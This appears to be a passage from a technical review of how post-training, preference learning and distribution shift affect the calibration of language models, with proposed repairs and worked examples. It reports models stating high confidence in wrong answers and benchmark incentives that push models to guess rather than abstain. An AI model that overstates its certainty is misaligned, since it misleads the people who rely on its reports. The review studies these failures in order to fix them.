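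DPO adds a problem of its own when a pair of replies has been judged only once. Its loss for each judgement is −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the lead in reward that the model gives the preferred reply. The slope of this loss, −σ(−m), is always negative, so with a single judgement a larger lead always lowers the loss. If 100 people had judged the same pair and 70 had chosen reply A, the 30 votes for the other reply would raise the loss when A's lead grew too large, and the total would be lowest at a lead of about 0.85, where σ(m) = 0.7.

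Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the result preference collapse, meaning that the model favours the preferred reply by more than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Huang and colleagues prove that the lead grows without limit on facts the model doesn't know. But their theorem describes the pull on the training pairs and doesn't establish how far the effect spreads to other questions. The pull also fades quickly, and at m = 5 the slope is under 1% of its maximum.

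The experiments fit a problem that becomes serious mainly with heavy training. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a post-trained Mistral-7B that already made 1,615 confident errors on their questions. One pass through 3,000 preference pairs raised this to 1,630, and eight passes raised it to 2,409, by which point accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 43.8%. Preference training doesn't always do this much harm. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the lead. Xiao and colleagues chose four models because they were notably badly calibrated after alignment, and mention that Meta's official version of Llama-3.1-8B had decent calibration in their tests.

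According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident replies higher, whether or not the replies are correct. Training on such scores can push a policy to sound certain even when its other outputs show doubt. This effect differs from the sharpening described above, which affects token probabilities and would occur even with a perfect reward.

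Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a further cause, ownership bias. They showed six models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as coming from the user. Models were more confident in their "own" answers, by 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The gap for stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Since the models hadn't necessarily chosen the answers placed in their replies, the position of the text alone was enough to raise confidence.

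Benchmarks may add to the pressure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, while abstaining scores nothing, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead, answering would raise the expected score only when p − 3(1 − p) is positive, where p is the chance of being right, so only when p exceeds 75%. The argument explains why models rarely abstain, but not by itself why a model that guesses also states high confidence in the guess, since current scoring doesn't take stated confidence into account.

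### Whether the model still knows how sure it is

A model can answer A 99.9% of the time without estimating that A is 99.9% likely to be true. Similarly, a person who thinks A has an 80% chance of being right, and must give one answer, will give A every time. A base model's probability of saying A is a forecast of how the text will continue, and with a suitable prompt it approximates the probability that A is true. After training for reward, it measures how good A is as a response. On this view, post-training changes what token probabilities mean, so we can infer little about the model's knowledge from their high ECE. If the view is right, the model should still give reasonable probabilities when asked for them.

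Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount an early finding by Tian and colleagues (2023) that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own tests of six models, however, post-training worsened the calibration of stated confidence too. When asked for a percentage for each of the four options on MMLU questions, base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format. With phrases instead of percentages, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

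These values are not directly comparable to the lower ECE of 0.22 for the answer letters. The probabilities of the four letters must add up to 1, so their average is always 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. Four separately stated percentages can have any average, and a model that gives 80% for every option has an ECE of 0.55 from that average alone.

The counterargument has more support when confidence is judged by how well it ranks answers. Xie and colleagues tested five post-trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. For open-ended answers, they asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, was between 0.75 and 0.81. Confidence often jumped from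 near zero to near one as accuracy crossed some level, so it still distinguished likely errors from likely successes but lost most of the gradations between them.

The models' internal states contain similar information. Huang and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. After ten passes of DPO, the classifiers still reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and later layers, close to their results before DPO. This suggests that the information needed for a repair is still there. It doesn't prove that the model has a belief it fails to report, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can find a pattern that the model itself doesn't use.

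Even a base model's distribution is an imperfect guide to belief. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that rewording a question can change the distribution of answers, although a belief about the answer should depend only on the question's meaning. They recommend sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question, and report that this improves uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy.

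Only scattered calibration figures exist for frontier models, and none compares a model with its base version. Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU and found an ECE of 0.05 to 0.08 for stated confidence, depending on the bins, which is far better than the small open models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models short answers about happiness written by three people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender, and random guessing would get one in three right.

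| Model | Correct | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most accurate model was underconfident, and the least accurate was the most confident. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated with correctness or higher for wrong answers. But the test used only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest of their writers sounds the oldest. It shows that current models can be very confident while performing at chance, but not how often this happens or whether post-training caused it.

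### Making honesty pay

If rewards cause part of the problem, a better reward might prevent it. Ordinary training on questions with checkable answers pays y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A natural change is to have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and to subtract the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

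p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) in the stated confidence q, where p is the chance that the answer is right. The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected reward is highest at q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. When q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

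Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With the logarithmic score, an honest report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.30 at p = 0.2. A model could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. The Brier penalty has the same problem if its weight is more than 1. With a weight of 3, an honest report at p = 0.2 earns 0.2 − 3 × 0.16 = −0.28.

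The Brier term rewards a model for ranking its answers well, as well as for stating calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model states 50% for a large group of answers, half of which are right. Its average reward is 0.25. If it learns to split them into two equal groups with 90% and 10% chances of being right, and states those probabilities, its average reward rises to (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. But this incentive applies only to the number stated in the reply. The probability of the answer's tokens will still approach 1, since giving the best answer every time earns the most reward. The scheme also needs a way to determine whether each answer is right. If a learned judge supplies y, the optimal q is the probability that the judge will approve the answer.

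### Repairing a model after training

Other repairs leave the original training alone or change it only slightly. The table compares each repaired model with its unrepaired counterpart. For bounded margins, the counterpart is a model trained with ten passes of ordinary DPO.

| Repair | ECE | AUROC | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.14–0.20 → 0.02–0.07 | Not measured | Multiple choice, same sources as the training questions |
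| The same models on a new source | 0.09–0.13 → 0.02–0.07 | Not measured | ARC-Challenge, school science questions |
| Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning (Xie and colleagues) | 0.163 → 0.034 | 0.806 → 0.879 | The seven tasks used in training |
| Bounded margins in DPO (Huang and colleagues) | 0.410 → 0.363 | 0.615 → 0.781, confident answers only | PopQA and TriviaQA |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning is simple. Xiao and colleagues trained four aligned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU and two similar collections. Adding an explicit penalty on ECE made little difference, because the log loss on the letters is already a proper scoring rule. The recalibrated models chatted about as well as the originals, winning between 46% and 62% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4.

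A second version, also trained on the text of the questions, raised accuracy on questions from the same sources by 17 to 23 points, with an ECE of 0.05 to 0.10. On ARC-Challenge it was about as accurate as the first version, so most of that extra gain didn't carry over. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE with a threshold, the best accuracy a given architecture can reach with perfect calibration. A model below the threshold can become better calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it the two conflict. They leave open how to find the threshold for a real model.

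Temperature scaling, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning, divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. It can't change which option a model picks, so accuracy stays the same. On ARC-Challenge, it gave a slightly lower ECE than fine-tuning for two of the four models and a much higher one for the other two. Both tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure calibration on long answers.

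Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that a repair can restore ranking. They started with a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained three copies on the same data with different methods. Supervised tuning produced the gains in the table. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.809 and the ECE was 0.135. DPO brought the ECE to 0.117 but lowered the AUROC to 0.785. The small ECE improvements under GRPO and DPO came largely from higher accuracy, which moved closer to the model's inflated confidence without making that confidence more informative.

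The effect of tuning on accuracy depended on the training text. When Xie and colleagues tuned the model on the original solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy there fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used the model's own correct solutions, it rose to 94.6%. The tuning also restored the middle of the confidence scale. In a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 had increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%. After tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. These results are all from tasks the model trained on, so they don't establish how far the repair extends to unfamiliar inputs.

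Bounded margins work during preference training. Huang and colleagues cap the lead m that can still lower the DPO loss, at

cap = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln V),

where H is the reference model's uncertainty (entropy) about the first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. When the reference model is certain, the cap is 3.8, equivalent to a 98% chance that people prefer the reply. When it has no idea at all, the cap is 1.4, or 80%.

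Capping mostly prevents further harm. The capped version made 2.4% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO after one pass of training and 35.3% fewer after eight, but most of the second figure reflects how badly ordinary DPO does after that many passes. Before DPO, the model made 1,615 confident errors with an ECE of 0.357. After ten passes, the capped version made 1,480 with an ECE of 0.363. The base version of Mistral-7B made fewer than 100. Ranking among confident answers did improve on the model before DPO, with AUROC rising from 0.686 to 0.781.

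Some methods need no retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked. Their test covers all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will reduce ECE. They measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much the method helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

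Huang and colleagues tried five methods that act while the model answers, including prompts that encourage doubt and voting among several samples. With settings that kept at least 97% of correct answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. Stronger settings removed more errors but also more correct answers. For example, a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" when unsure eliminated 75% of its confident errors and 35% of its confident correct answers.

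Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate a model without knowing any correct answers. They draw two answers to each of a few hundred questions and record whether the two agree. The share of agreements at a given confidence score estimates how consistent the model is at that score. They then fit a rising step function from score to agreement, after which the model needs only one answer per question. This substantially improved calibration against the true answers in tests on nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general questions. The step function keeps the order of the original scores, apart from creating ties, so ranking answers better requires a better score. They can train such a score from the model's internal state, again using only agreement.

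The method comes with a theorem that makes no assumption about the distribution of questions, provided future ones come from the same source. The calibration error with respect to agreement shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of questions used for the fit. This is slow: halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions. And agreement is only a stand-in for correctness. At any stated confidence,

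error against correctness ≤ error against agreement + |accuracy − agreement|.

More questions shrink the first term but don't change the second. In the models that Huang and colleagues tested, two thirds of confident errors stayed the same on resampling. Because the samples agree on these wrong answers, a confidence score fitted to agreement will rate them as nearly certain.

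## What unfamiliar inputs do to calibration

Recalibration relies on past cases, so it works only if future cases come from the same source. That condition fails under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was fitted or tested on. Developers sometimes cause the shift by training a model against a reward, but often it comes from new users or worse data.

### Four kinds of shift

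| Shift | What changes | Example | Can unlabelled new inputs correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, but not the rule linking inputs to outcomes | A model tested mostly on everyday medical questions now gets many specialist ones | Yes, if the old labelled data include enough inputs of the new kind |
| Label shift | The base rates, while inputs with the same outcome look as they did before | Half the requests in a test set are harmful, but only 1% in use are | Yes |
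| Changed rule | The outcome that goes with a given input | People in another country rate the same text differently | No |
| Missing evidence | How much the input reveals about the outcome | A video arrives without two thirds of its frames | Not alone, but developers can remove the same evidence from old labelled cases |

Covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, can spoil calibration even though the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Suppose that 90% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are to everyday questions, where it is right 85% of the time, and 10% are to specialist questions, where it is right 35% of the time. Overall, the model is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If the two kinds of question become equally common, it will still report 80% confidence but be right only 60% of the time.

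Developers can correct this without new labels by weighting each old case by its density ratio, here 5 for specialist questions and about 0.56 for everyday ones. They can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. Multicalibration would have prevented the problem if specialist questions had been one of its groups. Weighting can't help with inputs that have no counterpart in the old data.

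Label shift has an even simpler remedy. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and a share π of new requests is harmful, then

flagged share = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π).

Developers can observe the flagged share without labels and solve for π, the share of requests that are harmful. If the classifier flags 10.8% of requests, π is 1%. They then multiply each request's odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If half of the test set was harmful, that ratio is 1/99. A request rated 90% likely to be harmful has its odds cut from 9 to 1 to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

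Unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in the labelling rule, because the inputs can look the same under both rules. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) uses RTP-LX, a collection in which three annotators from each of 38 places rated versions of the same texts. The local toxicity rating differed from the English one in 54% of 7,400 pairs. Across all eight kinds of rating, the figure was 22%. Translation and the small number of annotators may explain some of the disagreement, but probabilities calibrated to the English ratings could still be badly wrong elsewhere.

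### Corrupted images and missing frames

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large test, applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard image collections. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave a low ECE under mild corruption, but the ECE rose as the corruption grew stronger. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE over all the corruptions from 0.102 to 0.072. But on data about clicks on advertisements, where the shift replaced some features with random values, it raised the median from 0.097 to 0.113.

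Newer and larger networks have the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. They trained the classifiers on clean satellite and aerial images, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images was about 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder, and nearly all of the error was overconfidence.

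They also dropped the least confident 10% of predictions, as a system that refers doubtful cases to a person would. The resulting gain in accuracy fell to zero as the corruption grew, and for four encoders it turned slightly negative. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because dropping a tenth of the predictions can raise an accuracy of a by at most a/9. That limit is about 9 points at the 84% accuracy seen on clean images, but under 2 points at the 15% seen under the heaviest cloud.

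A second measure from the same tests shows the effect on the ranking more clearly. It averages the error rate over every possible cut-off and subtracts the average for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, this excess would be −a · ln a, approximated in the last column.

| Cloud | Accuracy | Excess error, measured | Excess error, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
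| Grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The excess rose from about a quarter of the random value to about 70% of it. On average, confidence lost most, but not all, of its power to rank predictions.

The evidence that missing information harms calibration is weak. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only 6. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when its evidence is insufficient. But calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, and mean stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, so confidence stayed close to accuracy. With a confidence threshold of 0.71,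 the system answered 64% of the questions with up to 18 frames and 54% with 6, and its error rate on the questions it answered stayed at about 9%.

Token probabilities tracked accuracy less closely. When Ortiz took frames only from the first half of each video, accuracy in a simpler answer format fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the mean probability of the chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With 300 questions, a gap this size is weak evidence at best.

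### Language models outside English

Translating a question changes the input but should not change the correct answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same exam questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages, while its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

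Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as underconfident outside English, which would call for raising its confidence rather than lowering it as usual. But the model can't be underconfident in Chinese, where its accuracy was 23% and its reported ECE was 0.42, because an underconfident model's ECE can't exceed its accuracy. The effect on ranking is more consistent. Outside English, confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones in all eight families, with AUROC 6 to 16 points lower. ECE alone can miss this drop. For Qwen3, which was pretrained on text in 119 languages, ECE rose only from 0.121 to 0.137, but AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

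Šuppa and Kopčan tested whether confidence thresholds set in English hold in eleven other languages. They studied models that return a probability for each answer an application allows. For each task, they used 250 English cases to set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at 5%. On XNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, that rate was at most 5.1% in English, but 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French for the six models they could assess. One small model, Kev-4B, averaged 22.4% over Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have much less text on the web.

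The other task, MASSIVE, sorts short requests into 60 types. Error rates there mostly stayed near the target, but fewer answers passed the threshold. For a model called Jev, 47% of answers passed in English and 11% in Swahili. A threshold fitted on English can therefore be too lax for one task and very restrictive for another, even in the same languages.

Confident wording can also be less reliable outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base versions in every language tested.

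### Why a correction fitted on old data need not transfer

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, chosen to match confidence to accuracy on a particular dataset. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers the 90% to 80%. On harder questions, where the model is right only 60% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, the corrected confidence is still 20 points too high. On easier questions, where it is right 95% of the time, the correction increases the error from 5 points to 15.

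Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures from different sources on multiple-choice exam questions. The "other data" in the table is Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with replies.

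| Model | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on other data made calibration worse for two of the four models. Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model instead, with a loss that discourages near-certain predictions. Fine-tuning this way on Alpaca lowered ECE on the exam questions to between 0.04 and 0.11, so a repair learned on other data can transfer. However, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 8 points. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, which had worked well in Xiao and colleagues' tests, left ECE at 0.17 or more for all four models. It did no better with matching data, so the shift can't fully explain the poor result.

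Labelled examples from the new conditions help much more than a better recalibration formula. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier that flags several kinds of unsafe text. On texts from a new domain, it scored 0.18 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two standard recalibration methods fitted on the old texts raised the score to only 0.22. Fitting a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 labelled texts from the new domain raised it to 0.70 on the remaining 348.

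A correction that uses the model's internal states can transfer to similar questions. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers trained on those states worked reasonably well on new question sets from the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently across domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of factual questions and applied to another lowered ECE by about 14 points on average but raised AUROC by only 0.2 points. It transferred less well to or from PopQA, which has many obscure subjects.

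Some evidence suggests, however, that calibration can carry over to unfamiliar inputs. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) used estimates of correctness to decide which tokens a model may sample, and estimates based on general instruction data worked nearly as well as those based on data from the target task. The paper attributes this to a fairly stable relation between token confidence and correctness. But the test measured task performance, which can stay good even when the probabilities are miscalibrated.

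### What ensembles and detectors add

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. On unfamiliar inputs the networks' predictions often differ, which makes the average less confident. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures, ensembles of ten networks had a median ECE of 0.032, less than half that of temperature scaling. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. The ensembles' calibration still worsened as the corruption grew.

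Averaging an ensemble's predictions can't expose a mistake that all its members share. Lehmann and colleagues combined five classifiers that used the same frozen encoder, which may be why the gains were small. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.026 under grade 3 cloud but raised it by 0.027 under grade 5. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images.

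A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an input lies from the training data, often using the network's internal representation. It can flag an input as risky even when the model's confidence is high. But an unusual input isn't necessarily a difficult one. When Ortiz heavily compressed the video frames, the error rate rose by only 0.6 points. A detector will also miss a change in the rule that determines the correct answer, because the inputs still look familiar.

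Lehmann and colleagues suggest detectors as a more promising basis for abstention than confidence, but leave the question open. Their measurements give one reason for doubt. Under corruption, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were, as a group, more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, and their representations changed less, so a detector that relies on those representations would have less change to detect.

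### Which failures preserve the ranking

Label shift makes the probabilities wrong but leaves their order intact, because it multiplies every case's odds by the same factor. Errors that only stretch or shift the confidence scale also preserve the order. In either case, a small labelled sample from the new conditions is enough to find a new threshold. Removing video frames also seems to have left the order largely intact, since the old threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%.

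Covariate shift can damage the ranking when confidence means different things for different inputs. In the medical example, specialist answers given with 80% confidence are right 35% of the time, but they rank above everyday answers given with 70% confidence, even if those are right 70% of the time. This happens more often when there are more specialist questions. Translation weakened the ranking in every model family that Zhou and colleagues tested, and heavy cloud removed most of it. A change in the rule for what counts as toxic can even reverse the order, if the texts that were most likely to count as toxic are now among the least likely. Neither a new threshold nor a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can repair a damaged ranking.

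## Reward models that read preferences as probabilities

A ranking is enough to choose the better of two replies, but RLHF also requires an estimate of how much better it is, because the gap in reward determines how far training moves the policy towards it. Developers infer that gap from probabilities, assuming that the more often people prefer a reply, the larger the gap.

### From votes to rewards

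Let p be the share of people who prefer reply A to reply B, and let g be the lead in reward that the model gives A. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of σ(g), where σ is the logistic function. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. For a pair that many people have judged, this means minimising

L(g) = −p · ln σ(g) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(g)).

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the real one. Solving for the lead gives the log-odds of the preference:

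g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A model that puts a 73% share at 95% therefore infers a lead of 2.9 instead of 1.

The inflated lead still has the right sign, so A still ranks above B. The inflation does harm when the reward has to balance several goals. Suppose 73% of people prefer a helpful reply to an unhelpful one that is equally safe (a lead of 1), and 88% prefer a safe reply to an unsafe one that is equally helpful (a lead of 2). If the rewards add up, a safe but unhelpful reply scores 1 point higher than a helpful but unsafe one. If the model overestimates only the first share, at 95%, helpfulness becomes worth 2.9 points and the unsafe reply scores 0.9 points higher. The model still ranks replies correctly on each goal alone, but it reverses the trade-off between them. Multiplying both leads by the same factor would preserve the trade-off and affect training in the same way as weakening the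 penalty for drifting from the reference model.

An error in a preference probability changes the inferred reward difference most when people nearly all agree. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point changes the reward difference by about 0.04. Going from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7, and at 100% it is infinite. So the reward error can be bounded by a constant multiple of the probability error only if the probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1.

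Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 points to every reply's reward changes none of the predicted preferences, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using the scores as a safety filter. For the same reason, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a fixed scale of ratings. Some training replies are labeled "good", "normal" or "bad" to anchor the scale, so developers can set a threshold for an acceptable reply.

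### When people disagree for reasons the model can't see

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward, but people often disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

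Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points from a mention of the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 point because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of users prefer the reply without it, so a reward model that predicts this percentage exactly scores the reply with the mention 1.4 lower and ranks the two replies in the wrong order.

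More comparisons wouldn't help. If low-income users gained only 2 points, leaving the grant out would be better on average, but everyone would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that learns only from comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility.

If developers compare all pairs equally often, the fit instead recovers the order of the options' Borda counts. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each option's reward is zero, so the option's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate. Options with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards put the options in the same order as their real win rates.

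The Borda count can give the wrong order even if the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. Take three replies and three groups of people:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A has the highest average utility, and 55% of people prefer it to B and to C. Its Borda count is therefore 55%. B's is 70%, because almost everyone prefers B to C. With unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit is:

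| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 39% |
| A or C | 55% | 71% |
| B or C | 95% | 79% |

The fit ranks B above A. It gets each reply's overall win rate right, yet it is 16 points off on every pair.

Hidden context can distort the ranking when an option matters far more to some people than to others, as the grant does, but not when it adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

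The effect was measured on a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 4% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both.

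Their remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a range of utilities to each reply and scores the reply by the bottom 1% of that range. The better of two versions preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time, down from 25%, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time without it.

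### Truthful comparisons that teach false probabilities

Comparisons can also make a forecasting model worse, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot. For each comparison, the simulator draws an actual outcome, and a judge picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to it. The judge always answers truthfully, but an outcome can be close to what happened and still be unlikely.

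Suppose a ball lands on the left or the right with equal probability and never in the middle, and the answer closer to where it lands wins each comparison. "Middle" beats "left" when the ball lands on the right, and beats "right" when it lands on the left. Each of the three answers therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three a probability of one third, even though the ball never lands in the middle.

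In the experiment, a robot arm pushes a 4 cm cube past an object it should not touch. Each push can end in 12 ways. Shi and colleagues calculated the true probabilities of these outcomes by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was not given these values but had already learned the probabilities well. On new layouts, its estimates of hazard risk were off by 2.4 points on average.

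They then trained the model on 64 comparisons per condition with the Bradley-Terry loss. The probability it gave to outcomes that never occurred in a condition's 80 runs rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run of the experiment and 43% in another. In one condition, the estimated risk of a hazard was 36.7%, when the true risk was 20%.

Extra data didn't reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33% with 16 comparisons per condition and between 38% and 43% with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the loss would be lowest at about 38%. The coarseness of the simulation doesn't explain the result, since 34% to 37% of the probability was still misplaced when they used 252 combinations instead of 80. When they excluded four physically impossible outcomes, 27% to 30% was still misplaced.

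A loss that accounts for the judge's rule avoided the shift using the same comparisons. It adds up the model's probabilities for all outcomes that would have produced the judge's verdict. In the ball example, "left" beats "middle" only when the ball lands on the left, so a 50% win rate gives "left" a probability of 50%. "Right" also gets 50%, which leaves 0% for "middle". With this loss, the model in the experiment put only about 0.5% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred.

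A new threshold could remove the loss from wrongly blocked pushes, but the distortion also affected choices that use no threshold. When the robot chose the best of several pushes or none, its regret was 0.05 to 0.06 higher per decision than with the judge-aware loss, on a scale where a successful push is worth 1. Without the impossible outcomes, the difference was about 0.016. But when a hazard counted nine times as much as a success, the inflated risks acted as a safety margin, and the distorted model did better by 0.05 to 0.06 in the allow-or-block task. With 1,024 comparisons per condition, that advantage was no longer consistent.

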